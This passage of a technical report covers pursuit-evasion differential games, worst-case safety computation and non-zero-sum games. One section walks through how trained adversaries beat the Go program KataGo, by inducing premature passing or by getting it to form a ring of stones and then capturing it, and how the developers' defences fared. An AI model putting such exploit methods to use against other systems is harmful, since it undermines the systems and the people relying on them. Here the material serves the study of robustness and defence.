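At the last moment before capture, steering rotates the pedestrian's position around the car without changing the distance, so only forward speed helps the driver. If the pedestrian is at an angle φ from straight ahead, the car closes the gap at a rate of cos φ and the pedestrian can open it at a rate of μ. The car can therefore make the final approach only where cos φ is greater than μ. For a pedestrian half as fast as the car, this means within 60 degrees of straight ahead. Isaacs called this arc the usable part of the capture boundary.

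From each end of the arc, a curve runs back into the state space, and this curve is the barrier. *Complete Solution of the Lady in the Lake Scenario* (2024), which analyses a game between a swimmer and a pursuer on the shore, explains that neither player can force the state across a barrier to the opponent's side. If n is the direction perpendicular to the barrier, then at every point on it

min over u, max over v of [n·f(x, u, v)] = 0

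This resembles the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation without the 1, because the players are contesting which side of the curve the state is on, regardless of time. In the chauffeur game, a pedestrian between the two curves can't get out of the car's way in time, but one just outside them can sidestep it.

What happens next depends on whether the two curves meet. They lean towards each other, and if they meet, they enclose a patch in front of the car. The driver can catch only a pedestrian who starts inside the patch, and anyone else can evade capture forever. Following the curves back from the ends of the arc shows that they fail to meet when

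l > √(1 − μ²) + μ arcsin μ − 1

For μ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.128. If the car's turning radius is 5 metres, a capture distance of more than 64 centimetres guarantees eventual capture, but a well-placed pedestrian can escape if the capture distance is smaller. The car is twice as fast as the pedestrian in both cases, which would guarantee capture in simple pursuit.

Mahapatra and colleagues study the range in which capture always happens. Even there, the barrier matters because the capture time jumps as the state crosses it. On one side the driver turns towards the pedestrian, while on the other the driver must first steer away to make room for the turn. During part of this manoeuvre, the pedestrian's best strategy is to run after the car, because the driver can't reach someone who is close beside the car and inside its turning circle.

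The complete solution contains several more special curves, some of which Antony Merz described in his doctoral thesis. Coates works through the solution for Isaacs's original range in *An Investigation of the Homicidal Chauffeur Differential Game* because writers often cite the game, but its complete solution was not readily available. Merz also analysed a version with two cars, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses its barrier to check a numerical solver.

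### Who sees what, and when

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation has the minimum outside the maximum, as if the evader saw the pursuer's action before choosing its own. A game's information pattern specifies what each player knows when choosing, including what it knows about the other's current and past choices. Isaacs' condition holds when swapping the minimum and maximum makes no difference at any state and for any gradient. Then it doesn't matter which player sees the other's current action.

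Isaacs' condition holds in both of the games above because the players' actions contribute separate terms to the motion, just as each player's choice in the broom example affected only one of the two squares. It can fail when the effect of one action depends on the other. Suppose a sender and a jammer each choose one of two radio channels, and the message gets through only while the channels differ. The message always gets through if the sender sees the jammer's current choice before choosing, and never does if the jammer sees the sender's first. Bui and colleagues have to assume the condition before they can speak of the value of their drone game.

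A full strategy also has to specify how a player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. In the early 1970s, the mathematicians Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton used a now-standard definition in which a non-anticipative strategy assigns a response to every possible course of action by the opponent. If two courses of action are identical up to some time, the responses must be identical up to that time too. The player can't look ahead but may react without delay. The game can be evaluated with one player using such a strategy and then with the other, and the two values are equal under Isaacs' condition.

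*Usable boundary for visibility-based surveillance-evasion games* (2023) constructs concrete strategies of this kind for a game in which a pursuer tries to keep an evader in sight near an obstacle. If the obstacle has a suitable corner, there is a barrier that each player can prevent the other from crossing. Earlier work found no such barrier for a circular obstacle.

The lion-and-man problem shows how much can depend on the definition. A lion and a man, each a single point, have the same top speed and can't leave a circular arena. The mathematician Richard Rado popularised the question of whether the lion can catch the man. Bollobás, Leader and Walters (2009) recount in *Lion and Man* that the accepted answer was yes. The lion starts at the centre and stays on the radius between the centre and the man. If the man runs around the edge, the lion catches him within a quarter of a lap.

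In 1952, Abram Besicovitch showed that the man should leave the edge. He runs in straight legs. Each leg is at right angles to the radius he is on when it begins, and heads away from the lion's side of that radius. The lion is farther than the man from every point on the leg, so it can't catch him on it. By Pythagoras, a leg of length t adds t² to the square of the man's distance from the centre. If the legs have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, their total length is infinite, so the chase never ends. But their squares add up to only 0.41, so a man who starts halfway out in an arena of radius 1 never gets more than 0.82 from the centre.

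The man's victory also depends on other assumptions. The lion can get as close to him as it likes, so it would win if it had any reach at all. Bollobás and colleagues also cite a result by Hallard Croft that the lion can catch a man who, like the chauffeur's car, has a limit on how sharply he can turn. If the man's strategy is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the lion's path changes his only slightly, the lion can catch him by following some path.

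Bollobás and colleagues found arenas where the man has a strategy that always escapes and the lion also has one that always catches him. In one, the lion starts one unit directly above the man, and distance is measured so that a player can move sideways and vertically at full speed at the same time. The lion's strategy is to copy the man's sideways movement exactly while descending, which catches him within one time unit. The man's strategy is to run right, unless the lion's first movement was to the right at full speed, in which case he runs left. Once he is out from underneath the lion, he uses Besicovitch's escape strategy.

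Neither strategy depends on the opponent's future moves, and each beats every possible path of the opponent. But they can't be played against each other, because no pair of paths is consistent with both. The lion's rule is to copy the man's direction, and the man's rule is to run the opposite way from the lion. If the man runs right, the lion does too, so the man should have run left. The same contradiction arises if he runs left.

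This can't happen if either player commits to an action for some positive length of time before responding again. Bollobás and colleagues call such a strategy locally finite and prove that if one player has a locally finite winning strategy, the other has no winning strategy. Besicovitch's strategy is locally finite, so the man wins in the ordinary arena. *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (2017) uses the same result for games with several lions. Bollobás and colleagues would not require a fixed delay in the definition, because that would rule out natural strategies such as running straight at the man. But an engineer's controller has a delay anyway. If it reads its sensors a thousand times a second, it commits to each action for a millisecond, so it can't use the lion's copying strategy.

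In all these games, both players see the whole state. Isaacs thought restricting what they could see was the most important area for future research.

### A guidance law that already existed

In 1965, Yu-Chi Ho, Arthur Bryson and Sheldon Baron used a differential game to analyse proportional navigation, a rule that many missiles already followed. If the direction from missile to target stays fixed while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course. If the direction rotates, the missile accelerates sideways in proportion to the rate of rotation. With a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second, a rotation of 0.01 radians per second and a navigation constant of 3, the missile accelerates at 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity.

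Ho and his colleagues showed that this rule is an optimal strategy in a pursuit game with simplified dynamics. Suppose the two are close to a collision course and their speeds are steady, so that only sideways acceleration matters. The missile has to hit and wants to use little effort, where effort is its acceleration squared, added up over time. The target wants to make the missile use more, and pays γ² for each unit of its own effort. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation gives proportional navigation with the constant

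N = 3/(1 − 1/γ²)

If the target can't manoeuvre, N is 3. If γ is 2, N is 4, and the target's best reply is to accelerate a quarter as hard as the missile. As γ approaches 1, N grows without limit.

The same factor, 1 − 1/γ², appeared in the broom example, because this game penalizes the evader's effort just as H-infinity control penalizes the opponent's. As in that example, the solution can call for more effort than the controller, here the missile, can produce. Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques*, report that proportional navigation worked well until the early 1970s, but that by mid-decade forecasts of highly manoeuvrable aircraft and faster missiles had raised doubts about it.

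In *Differential Games and Manual Control*, Baron also tested a pursuit game on human operators. The payoff is the distance between the players at a fixed final time, and both players' controls are limited. According to Weintraub and colleagues, Baron compared manual piloting with the optimal strategy in this NASA work and concluded that the solution gave pilots useful information, though engineers did not yet accept it as a means of automatic control.

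### An opponent with a body

The evader in most pursuit games differs from the H-infinity opponent in several ways, as comparing the broom and chauffeur examples shows.

| | Broom | Homicidal chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| **State** | Lean of the broom | Pedestrian's position relative to the car |
| **Opponent's own motion** | None | Runs at a fixed speed |
| **Opponent's action set** | Any push, at a price | Any direction |
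| **Payoff** | Lean and effort, minus the opponent's energy charge | Time to capture |
| **End condition** | None | Pedestrian within the capture distance |

Pursuit-evasion games give the opponent a body, which is their most useful addition for modelling a controlled process with its own goals. The pedestrian is part of the state that the driver wants to change, whereas a draught is only an input to the broom. If the driver is the controller, the pedestrian is both something to be controlled and a source of actions. The pedestrian's speed can also be measured, while γ is a penalty the designer sets.

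But a pursuit game doesn't have to use these additions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning in pursuit-evasion differential game*, give the evader its own dynamics and penalize its control effort with weight γ², as in the missile game. Their guarantee requires the total energy of the evader's actions to be finite. An evader that kept dodging at constant strength in an endless chase would not satisfy that condition.

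The evader's aim still comes from the designer, who defines it as the pursuer's loss. Isaacs described a pedestrian hoping to hold out until rescue, but in his equations the pedestrian wants only to delay capture and has no other goal, such as finishing an errand or saving energy. Bui and colleagues' attacker does have a destination, but it succeeds exactly when the defender fails.

The evader's solved strategy is a fixed rule, like the worst disturbance in the broom example. Suppose the chauffeur's capture distance is 50 centimetres and the car's turning radius is 5 metres. This capture distance is below the 64-centimetre threshold for guaranteed capture, so a pedestrian who starts outside the patch in front of the car can escape forever. If a mechanic cuts the turning radius to 3 metres, the threshold falls to 38 centimetres and the chauffeur can always catch the pedestrian. A pedestrian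 following the old solution would keep making the same moves, including running after the car to stay inside a turning circle that has shrunk. A real pedestrian might see the car turn more sharply and try something else.

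## Can the worst case be computed?

The broom problem can be solved with one quadratic equation, and simple pursuit with only the difference between two speeds. Most real processes have no such formula, so engineers have to calculate the worst case numerically.

### Working backwards from failure

In the broom example, suppose the hand can now push with a strength of at most 1 and the draught with at most 0.4. The lean still changes as x' = x + u + w, and the controller fails if the lean reaches 1 in either direction. The safe set contains the states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the opponent does within its limits.

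If the broom leans to the right, the hand's best response is to push left at full strength, and the worst draught pushes right. The lean x then changes at the rate x − 0.6, so it grows from any starting value above 0.6. If the hand only has to keep the broom up for a time T, however, it can succeed from any starting lean below 0.6 + 0.4e^(−T).

| Time the broom must stay up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Forever |
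|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit of the safe set** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.6 |

The table shows the calculation from left to right. At the final moment, only the failure states are unsafe. Each step back in time adds states from which the opponent can force a failure before the end.

For a general process, let ℓ(x) be the margin between the state and failure, which for the broom is 1 − |x|. V(x, t) is the smallest margin that occurs between time t and the end if both players play optimally. Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, give the equation for V, which in this report's notation is

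min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w), ℓ(x) − V } = 0

with V = ℓ at the end. The first part is the Isaacs equation, with the controller now maximising because V is a safety margin. The second part keeps V from exceeding the present margin, so a process that has failed can't count as safe by recovering later. The opponent may react to the controller's current action, so the guarantee doesn't rely on secrecy.

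The solution is a safety certificate because the controller can avoid failure from every state where V is positive. It can also serve as a safety filter, a runtime check that replaces any proposed action that would take the system out of the safe set. Someone could do tricks with the broom at small leans, and the filter would push back at full strength only when the lean reached 0.6.

In 2005, Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published a numerical method for computing such sets, with aircraft collision avoidance as an example. Two aircraft fly at the same height, and the state consists of three numbers that give the position and heading of one relative to the other. Failure means coming too close. One aircraft steers to avoid a collision, and the calculation assumes that the other steers to cause one, which also covers a confused pilot.

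### Too many grid points

The standard method stores V at the points of a grid and updates every value at each step back in time. With 100 points per dimension, the aircraft example needs a million points. Six dimensions need 10^12 points, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per point, and 20 dimensions need 10^40. Engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Teoh and colleagues put the practical limit at fewer than six state variables. Using ten points per dimension would reduce a six-dimensional grid to a million points, but the points for leans from −1 to 1 would be 0.22 apart, which is too coarse to locate a boundary at 0.6.

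H-infinity control avoids the grid because its V is a quadratic function. For 20 state variables, the matrix P that defines V has only 210 distinct entries. But this works only for linear processes with no limits on the size of either player's inputs.

A designer can also avoid the full calculation by proposing a safe set and checking it. If the proposed set is all leans up to 0.5, the check is made at a lean of 0.5 with both players pushing as hard as they can. The lean then changes at the rate 0.5 − 1 + 0.4 = −0.1, so it shrinks and the set is safe. The set is smaller than necessary, but the guarantee inside it is sound. A function that describes such a set is called a control barrier function. Wang and colleagues, whose pursuit game penalises the evader's effort, use these functions to keep the pursuer away from moving obstacles. Their method needs a bound on the obstacles' speed, but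 doesn't require knowing how the obstacles will move. A suitable function can be hard to find for a process with many state variables.

### Learning the value function

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. Training requires no solved examples. The program picks random states and times, measures how badly the network's V violates the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. Training starts near the end of the game, where V is ℓ, and gradually extends to earlier times. A small violation at the sampled points does not limit the error elsewhere, and Teoh and colleagues describe the training as slow and inaccurate.

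A second approach trains a controller and an opponent together. In ISAACS, a method from 2023, one network learns to keep the process safe while another learns disturbances that make it fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, which suits safety poorly because an hour without a crash doesn't make up for a crash. ISAACS instead uses a learning rule adapted for safety. Teoh and colleagues warn that such joint training can be unstable because each network is learning against an opponent that keeps changing.

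MADR keeps DeepReach's single network and adds examples from simulated play. Each simulation starts from a random state, and the opponent follows the strategy derived from the current V. The program tries 100 sequences of control actions, searches again around the best one, and repeats this for ten rounds. The best result becomes a training target for V. The program also fixes the controller's strategy and searches for the most damaging disturbance. Training took 3.6 to 5.4 hours on one graphics card.

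Teoh and colleagues first tested MADR on a simulated drone that had 13 state variables and had to avoid a pillar in adverse wind. Over 100,000 runs, MADR kept the drone safe in 98.9 per cent and ISAACS in 86.6 per cent. These figures are averages over sampled runs, whereas an opponent who could choose the starting state would look for one from which the controller fails.

The second test was a pursuit game between two vehicles with fixed speeds and limited turning rates. It has six state variables, few enough for Teoh and colleagues to solve it on a grid for comparison. In the grid solution, the pursuer can force a capture within three seconds from 7.51 per cent of the test region. MADR's estimate was 7.82 per cent, DeepReach's 4.60 and ISAACS's 0.37. ISAACS therefore missed at least 95 per cent of these unsafe states, but it still scored 0.928 out of 1 for overlap with the grid solution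 because most of the region is safe.

Teoh and colleagues then started 100 chases from states just inside the safe set and paired every evader with every pursuer. The table gives the number of captures.

| Evader | Pursuer from the same method | Pursuer from the grid solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid solution** | 10 | 10 |
| **MADR** | 17 | 17 |
| **DeepReach** | 45 | 71 |
| **ISAACS** | 32 | 60 |

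These starting states are supposed to be safe, so even the grid solution's 10 captures suggest some numerical error. The ISAACS row shows a larger problem. An engineer who tested that evader only against the pursuer it had trained with would expect a capture rate of about a third, but a better pursuer catches it well over half the time.

The same gap can arise with any trained opponent, because for a fixed controller

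damage by a trained opponent ≤ damage by the worst admissible opponent

A win by the trained opponent shows that the controller has a weakness, but a loss doesn't rule one out, because a better opponent might still win. The barrier function for the broom, by contrast, never accepts an unsafe state, though it may reject a safe one.

With 20 state variables, there is no grid solution to compare against. In a game between two simulated drones, no pursuer caught MADR's evader more than 7 times in 100. But MADR's pursuers were not the worst opponents for every evader. A pursuer that planned by sampling action sequences caught one of the other evaders 29 times, while MADR's best pursuer caught it 25 times.

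Teoh and colleagues also flew a real drone against a humanoid robot controlled by a human operator. They modeled the humanoid as being as mobile as a drone, which overstates its real mobility, but the humanoid's knee still occasionally hit the drone. They leave error bounds and formal safety guarantees to future work.

### Go as a test case

A failure in a robot experiment could come from a poor model of the robot. Go avoids this problem because its rules specify every legal move. Both players also see the whole board, and the game is zero-sum. They take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins.

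KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and this estimate is a learned value function much like DeepReach's. KataGo trains by playing against itself. It also searches possible continuations before each move, and about 64 search steps, called visits, are enough for superhuman play.

Idealised self-play provably converges to a saddle point, which suggests that a very strong program may have few exploitable weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training programs, called adversaries, to beat one frozen version of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict replies when planning ahead. It trained first against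 early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After KataGo was given a rule against premature passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

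They trained another adversary against the repaired program. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

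The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The attack also worked against other Go programs. Keeping a program's network private is therefore a weak defence, because an attacker can practise on a public one.

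### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games at positions with the ring pattern. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued these attacks against later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences.

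In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against the resulting systems. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each version.

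| Version of the program | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **2022, no defence** | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| **May 2023, trained on ring positions** | 4,096 | 47% |
| **December 2023, more such training** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **December 2023** | 65,536 | 27% |
| **May 2024, positions from newer attacks added** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **After nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% |

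The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI. The rows aren't a fair ranking of the defences, because the adversaries received different amounts of training. The adversaries all used some version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary that exploited it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

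The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, one new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defended program's training compute, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as the defensive training. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but they haven't shown it.

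Testing a defence only against an old adversary can easily make it look stronger than it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began with the ring pattern already on the board, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70.44 per cent against a purely convolutional network to 23.91 per cent against the mixed one. The mixed network handles these positions better, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it. KataGo's earlier defences had also looked good until someone trained new adversaries against them.

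These studies tested attacks on versions of KataGo no newer than May 2024. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has since released a transformer-based design. Neither source reports tests against newly trained adversaries, so it is an open question whether the ring attack still works on the current networks. Their greater playing strength doesn't show that they can resist it, because the version that lost 97.3 per cent of its games was already superhuman.

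Every adversary here trained against an unchanging program. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead keep updating while its opponents look for weaknesses. An attacker would then have no fixed target, but a worst-case guarantee would also have to cover the updates, including anything an opponent could deliberately teach the program by losing to it.

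## Does the guarantee survive if the process has its own goals?

The thermostat's owner could hold the error to 3 degrees whatever the tenant wanted. Any worst-case guarantee likewise holds whatever goals the process has, and the proof takes one step.

Let J(u, w) be the controller's cost when it follows rule u and the process behaves as w, and let W be the set of admissible behaviours. The designer picks a rule u* and computes V, the largest value of J(u*, w) over all w in W. The cost therefore can't exceed V as long as the process's behaviour stays in W. This bound doesn't depend on why the process behaves as it does, so it is the same whether w results from malice, habit, chance or a misguided wish to help.

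A process with goals, unlike a draught, can also watch the controller and respond. But once the designer has fixed the rule, the process still ends up following one course of action, and that course is in W too. An attacker who faces the same controller a thousand times may learn to cause a cost of V, but no more. KataGo's training produced no such bound, so there was no guaranteed limit on what its attackers could learn to do.

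The game in van den Broek, Engwerda and Schumacher (2000), *A Game Theoretic Approach to Linear Systems with L2-bounded Disturbances*, has two players, the designer and "the uncertainty", which has a fixed energy limit. At its saddle point (u*, w*),

J(u*, w) ≤ J(u*, w*) ≤ J(u, w*)

The left-hand inequality is the guarantee, and the right-hand one shows that no other controller can guarantee a lower cost. The guarantee holds even if nothing ever plays w*. As Starr and Ho (1969) observe in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, a player needs only its own cost function to calculate its minimax rule.

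The guarantee does depend on four conditions:

- W has to contain everything the process can actually do. If the draught is stronger than the designer allowed for, the bound no longer applies.
- The process can't know more than the designer assumed, and the controller can't know less. When the thermostat's owner randomised, the average error stayed at 3.4 degrees only if the tenant didn't see each evening's draw.
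- Actions have to affect the state as the model predicts, unless W also covers the model's errors.
- J has to measure what the controller's owner cares about. A tenant who can't push the temperature error above 3 degrees may still be able to double the heating bill.

The process's goals don't appear in any of these conditions, but they can affect whether the conditions hold. For example, a tenant who wants a cooler room has a reason to look for actions that the designer left out of W.

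### What the guarantee costs

A bound that holds for every motive has to allow for the worst one, which can mean giving up performance. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder. The owner can inspect the finished job (loose control) or approve every step (strict control). The builder can follow the plan, drift towards materials and methods the builder prefers, or sabotage the building. The table gives the owner's payoff (higher is better).

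| | Comply | Drift | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose control** | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| **Strict control** | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The worst outcome is −20 under loose control and 0 under strict control, so a worst-case designer chooses strict control. The owner gives up 5 if the builder would have complied anyway and 1 if the builder would have drifted.

If the owner is right that this builder always prefers to drift, loose control is better by 1. But if the builder sabotages the job, the owner gets −20 instead of 0. The owner is risking 20 to gain 1, so loose control is better on average only if the chance of sabotage is below 1 in 21. If a builder who doesn't sabotage the job would comply fully rather than drift, the gain is 5 and the threshold rises to 1 in 5.

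### What a zero-sum opponent can't want

Starr (1969), in a technical report also titled *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, describes a zero-sum game as a model of total conflict. A builder in a zero-sum game with the owner would sabotage the job under either kind of control, because sabotage always leaves the owner worst off. A more ordinary builder might have the payoffs shown second in each cell below. All amounts are in thousands of pounds.

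| | Comply | Drift | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose control** | 10, 6 | 4, 8 | −20, 0 |
| **Strict control** | 5, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

This builder shares some of the owner's aims, since neither wants the building damaged. If the owner chooses loose control, the builder drifts, and the owner gets 4 and the builder 8. Neither can get more by changing only their own choice.

The owner and the builder could both do better by bargaining. If the owner pays the builder a bonus of 3 for following the plan, the owner ends up with 7 and the builder with 9. Such a deal is impossible in a zero-sum game, because anything one player gains comes from the other.

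The owner could also use deterrence. Suppose the owner can inspect early and announces that control will stay loose if the builder complies and become strict otherwise. The builder now gets 6 for complying and 2 for drifting, so complying is better, and it gives the owner 10. The builder may not believe the threat, because carrying it out after drift leaves the owner with 3 instead of 4. But if the inspection catches sabotage in time, the owner is still guaranteed at least 0. Leader-follower incentive design studies rules like this as one way to use known goals.

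A zero-sum model also can't represent a builder who refuses an unsafe order. Suppose the owner doesn't realise that a wall holds up the floor above and orders the builder to remove it. A conscientious builder would refuse where a wholly opposed one would obey, but strict control might let the owner override the refusal. The owner's worst-case calculation would reveal this danger only if it included the owner's mistaken orders. Otherwise, the refusal would count as another departure from the plan.

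### Giving each player its own cost

Starr was a graduate student at Harvard when he and Yu-Chi Ho extended differential games to players with separate goals. In a zero-sum game, one value function is enough, because the second player's value is the first's with the sign reversed. Starr and Ho gave each player its own. For two players with running costs L₁ and L₂ and a fixed end time, the equations are

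∂V₁/∂t + min over u of [L₁ + ∇V₁·f(x, u, v*)] = 0

∂V₂/∂t + min over v of [L₂ + ∇V₂·f(x, u*, v)] = 0

Each player minimises its own cost against the other's best rule, so the two equations have to be solved together. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, which extends the saddle point to games that aren't zero-sum.

A chase with a single move shows what changes when the process has its own goals. The pursuer starts one unit behind the evader. They move simultaneously, the pursuer forward by p and the evader away by e, which leaves a gap of g = 1 + e − p. The pursuer tries to minimize g² + p², because it wants a small gap and little effort. The evader tries to minimize 2e² − g², because it wants a large gap and little effort, and its effort has twice the weight of the pursuer's.

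| | Pursuer's move | Evader's move | Final gap | Pursuer's cost | Evader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 | −0.22 |
| **Both ease off** | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| **Evader breaks the deal** | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.89 | −0.89 |
| **Pursuer breaks the deal** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

If both players ease off by the same amount, the gap stays the same and both save effort. But each is then tempted to break the deal, as in the prisoners' dilemma, where each of two prisoners gains by informing on the other, but both do better if neither informs than if both do.

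Starr and Ho found the same pattern in a continuous chase based on the 1965 missile game. When the pursuer used 0.8 times its equilibrium effort and the evader 0.71 times, both had lower costs than at equilibrium. The evader could then gain a little by raising its effort to 1.2 times the equilibrium level, but this would greatly increase the pursuer's cost. Many agreements were better for both players than the equilibrium, but the mathematics didn't determine which one to choose. Starr and Ho add that in some games a threat can force a player to accept an agreement worse than the equilibrium.

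The players' goals also affected whether the evader escaped. In the zero-sum version, each player benefits when the other uses effort. If the pursuer's effort is penalized heavily enough relative to the evader's, and the chase is long enough, the evader gets infinitely far away. When Starr and Ho let each player count only its own effort, without changing how either could move, the players' objective values stayed finite for every ratio of the two penalties.

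However, the pursuer in this second version has no worst-case guarantee. Its worst possible cost is infinite, because nothing limits how far the evader can move and the evader's effort no longer reduces the pursuer's cost. The one-move chase has the same problem, but if the evader can move at most one unit, the pursuer can guarantee a cost of no more than 2 by moving one unit itself. This is much more than its equilibrium cost of 0.89, but the guarantee holds whatever the evader wants.

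### Several equilibria and goals that must be known

Starr and Ho illustrate another difficulty with a couple who want to spend the evening together. He prefers football and she prefers a concert. If they both go to football, his cost is 0 and hers is 1, and if they both go to the concert, the costs are reversed. If they go to different events, each has a cost of 2. Going to either event together is an equilibrium, but if he chooses football and she chooses the concert, they get the worst outcome.

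In games that aren't zero-sum, a controller can correctly calculate an equilibrium and still do badly because the process is following a different one. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where all equilibria have the same cost and a strategy from one works equally well with a strategy from another. Starr adds that the equilibrium can change with what the players can measure. Even without random disturbances, players who observe the state throughout may follow a different path, at different costs, from players who fix their plans at the start. In an ordinary control problem without random disturbances, both approaches give the same path.

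The controller also has to know the process's goals. Starr assumes that each player knows its rivals' cost functions. He leaves it to future research to study games in which players have to infer those functions from the changing state, and games in which they don't know whether their rivals are using minimax strategies, using equilibrium strategies or acting as part of a coalition. Inferring goals from behaviour is harder if the process has a reason to conceal them.

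### A bound and a best guess together

Mixed H2/H-infinity control combines a worst-case guarantee with a separate cost for the controller. H2 control is the older average-case method. In the early 1990s, David Limebeer and his colleagues treated the combined problem for linear processes as a non-zero-sum game. *A Nash Game Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Control for Input-Affine Nonlinear Systems*, by Mylvaganam and Astolfi, extends this approach to nonlinear processes.

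The disturbance still maximises ∫(x² + u² − γ²w²) dt, but the controller now minimises only ∫(x² + u²) dt. The H-infinity game also subtracts the disturbance's weighted energy, γ²w², from the controller's cost. Without that term, the two costs no longer add up to zero.

For the broom at γ = 2, this means solving two linked quadratic equations. If the controller pushes back with P times the lean and the disturbance pushes with Q/4 times the lean, the equations are

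P² − 2P(1 + Q/4) − 1 = 0

Q²/4 + 2Q(1 − P) + 1 + P² = 0

The solution is P = 3.88 and Q = 3.24, so the disturbance pushes with 0.81 times the lean. The table compares the resulting controller with the two from the earlier broom example. The costs combine lean and effort, starting from x = 1.

| | Ordinary | H-infinity, γ = 2 | Mixed, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller's gain** | 2.41 | 3.10 | 3.88 |
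| **Cost on a calm day** | 2.41 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| **Cost against w = 0.81x** | 5.66 | 4.12 | 3.88 |
| **Largest ratio of output to disturbance** | 1.85 | 1.55 | 1.39 |

Of the three controllers, the mixed one performs best against the disturbance it was designed for and worst when there is no disturbance. Its bound on the ratio covers every disturbance of finite energy, but the controller minimizes its objective function only against the equilibrium disturbance. If the process producing the disturbance has other goals, the controller may use more effort than necessary, but its guarantee still holds.

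Even with a guarantee built in, the game has the usual difficulties of non-zero-sum games. Mylvaganam and Astolfi note that the linked equations may have no solution, one solution or several. To model a real process, the designer would also have to replace the disturbance's goal with the process's own, and then check that the bound still holds.

### Is the opponent a tool or a description?

The opponent in a robust control model can be a tool for designing the controller or can represent a real opponent. Economists have used it mainly as a design tool. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control for decision-makers, such as central banks, who don't fully trust their models of the economy. In Hansen and Sargent (2001), *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, a second player shifts the average of the model's random shocks to make the outcome as bad as possible.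 The second player's objective includes a penalty of θ times the squared shift, so θ corresponds to γ² in H-infinity control.

One of Hansen and Sargent's examples uses Laurence Ball's small model of an open economy, in which the central bank sets the interest rate to keep inflation and output steady. They compared an ordinary rule, designed as if the model were correct, with two robust rules. The ordinary rule did best if the model was correct, but the robust rules did better when the model was wrong in sufficiently damaging ways. The builder's table shows the same trade-off, although no one in Ball's economy is deliberately working against the bank.

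*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) uses a "malevolent" second agent to help the decision-maker find a rule's weak points and calculate bounds on its performance. It also proves that a decision-maker without an opponent can make the same choices if they trust the model but are more averse to risk, or if they minimise expected loss using suitably pessimistic forecasts.

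In the broom example, suppose the lean is 1, and the person holding the broom imagines no opponent but forecasts a draught that starts at 0.77 and dies away as e^(−1.32t). The push under the ordinary rule is 2.41, and preparing for the draught adds 0.68. Allowing for rounding, the total is 3.10, the same as the H-infinity controller's push at γ = 2. An observer who saw only the push couldn't tell whether the person believed in an opponent. Hansen and Sargent (2010) similarly treat a consumer's apparent pessimism as a tool for valuing things, and the consumer need not believe it.

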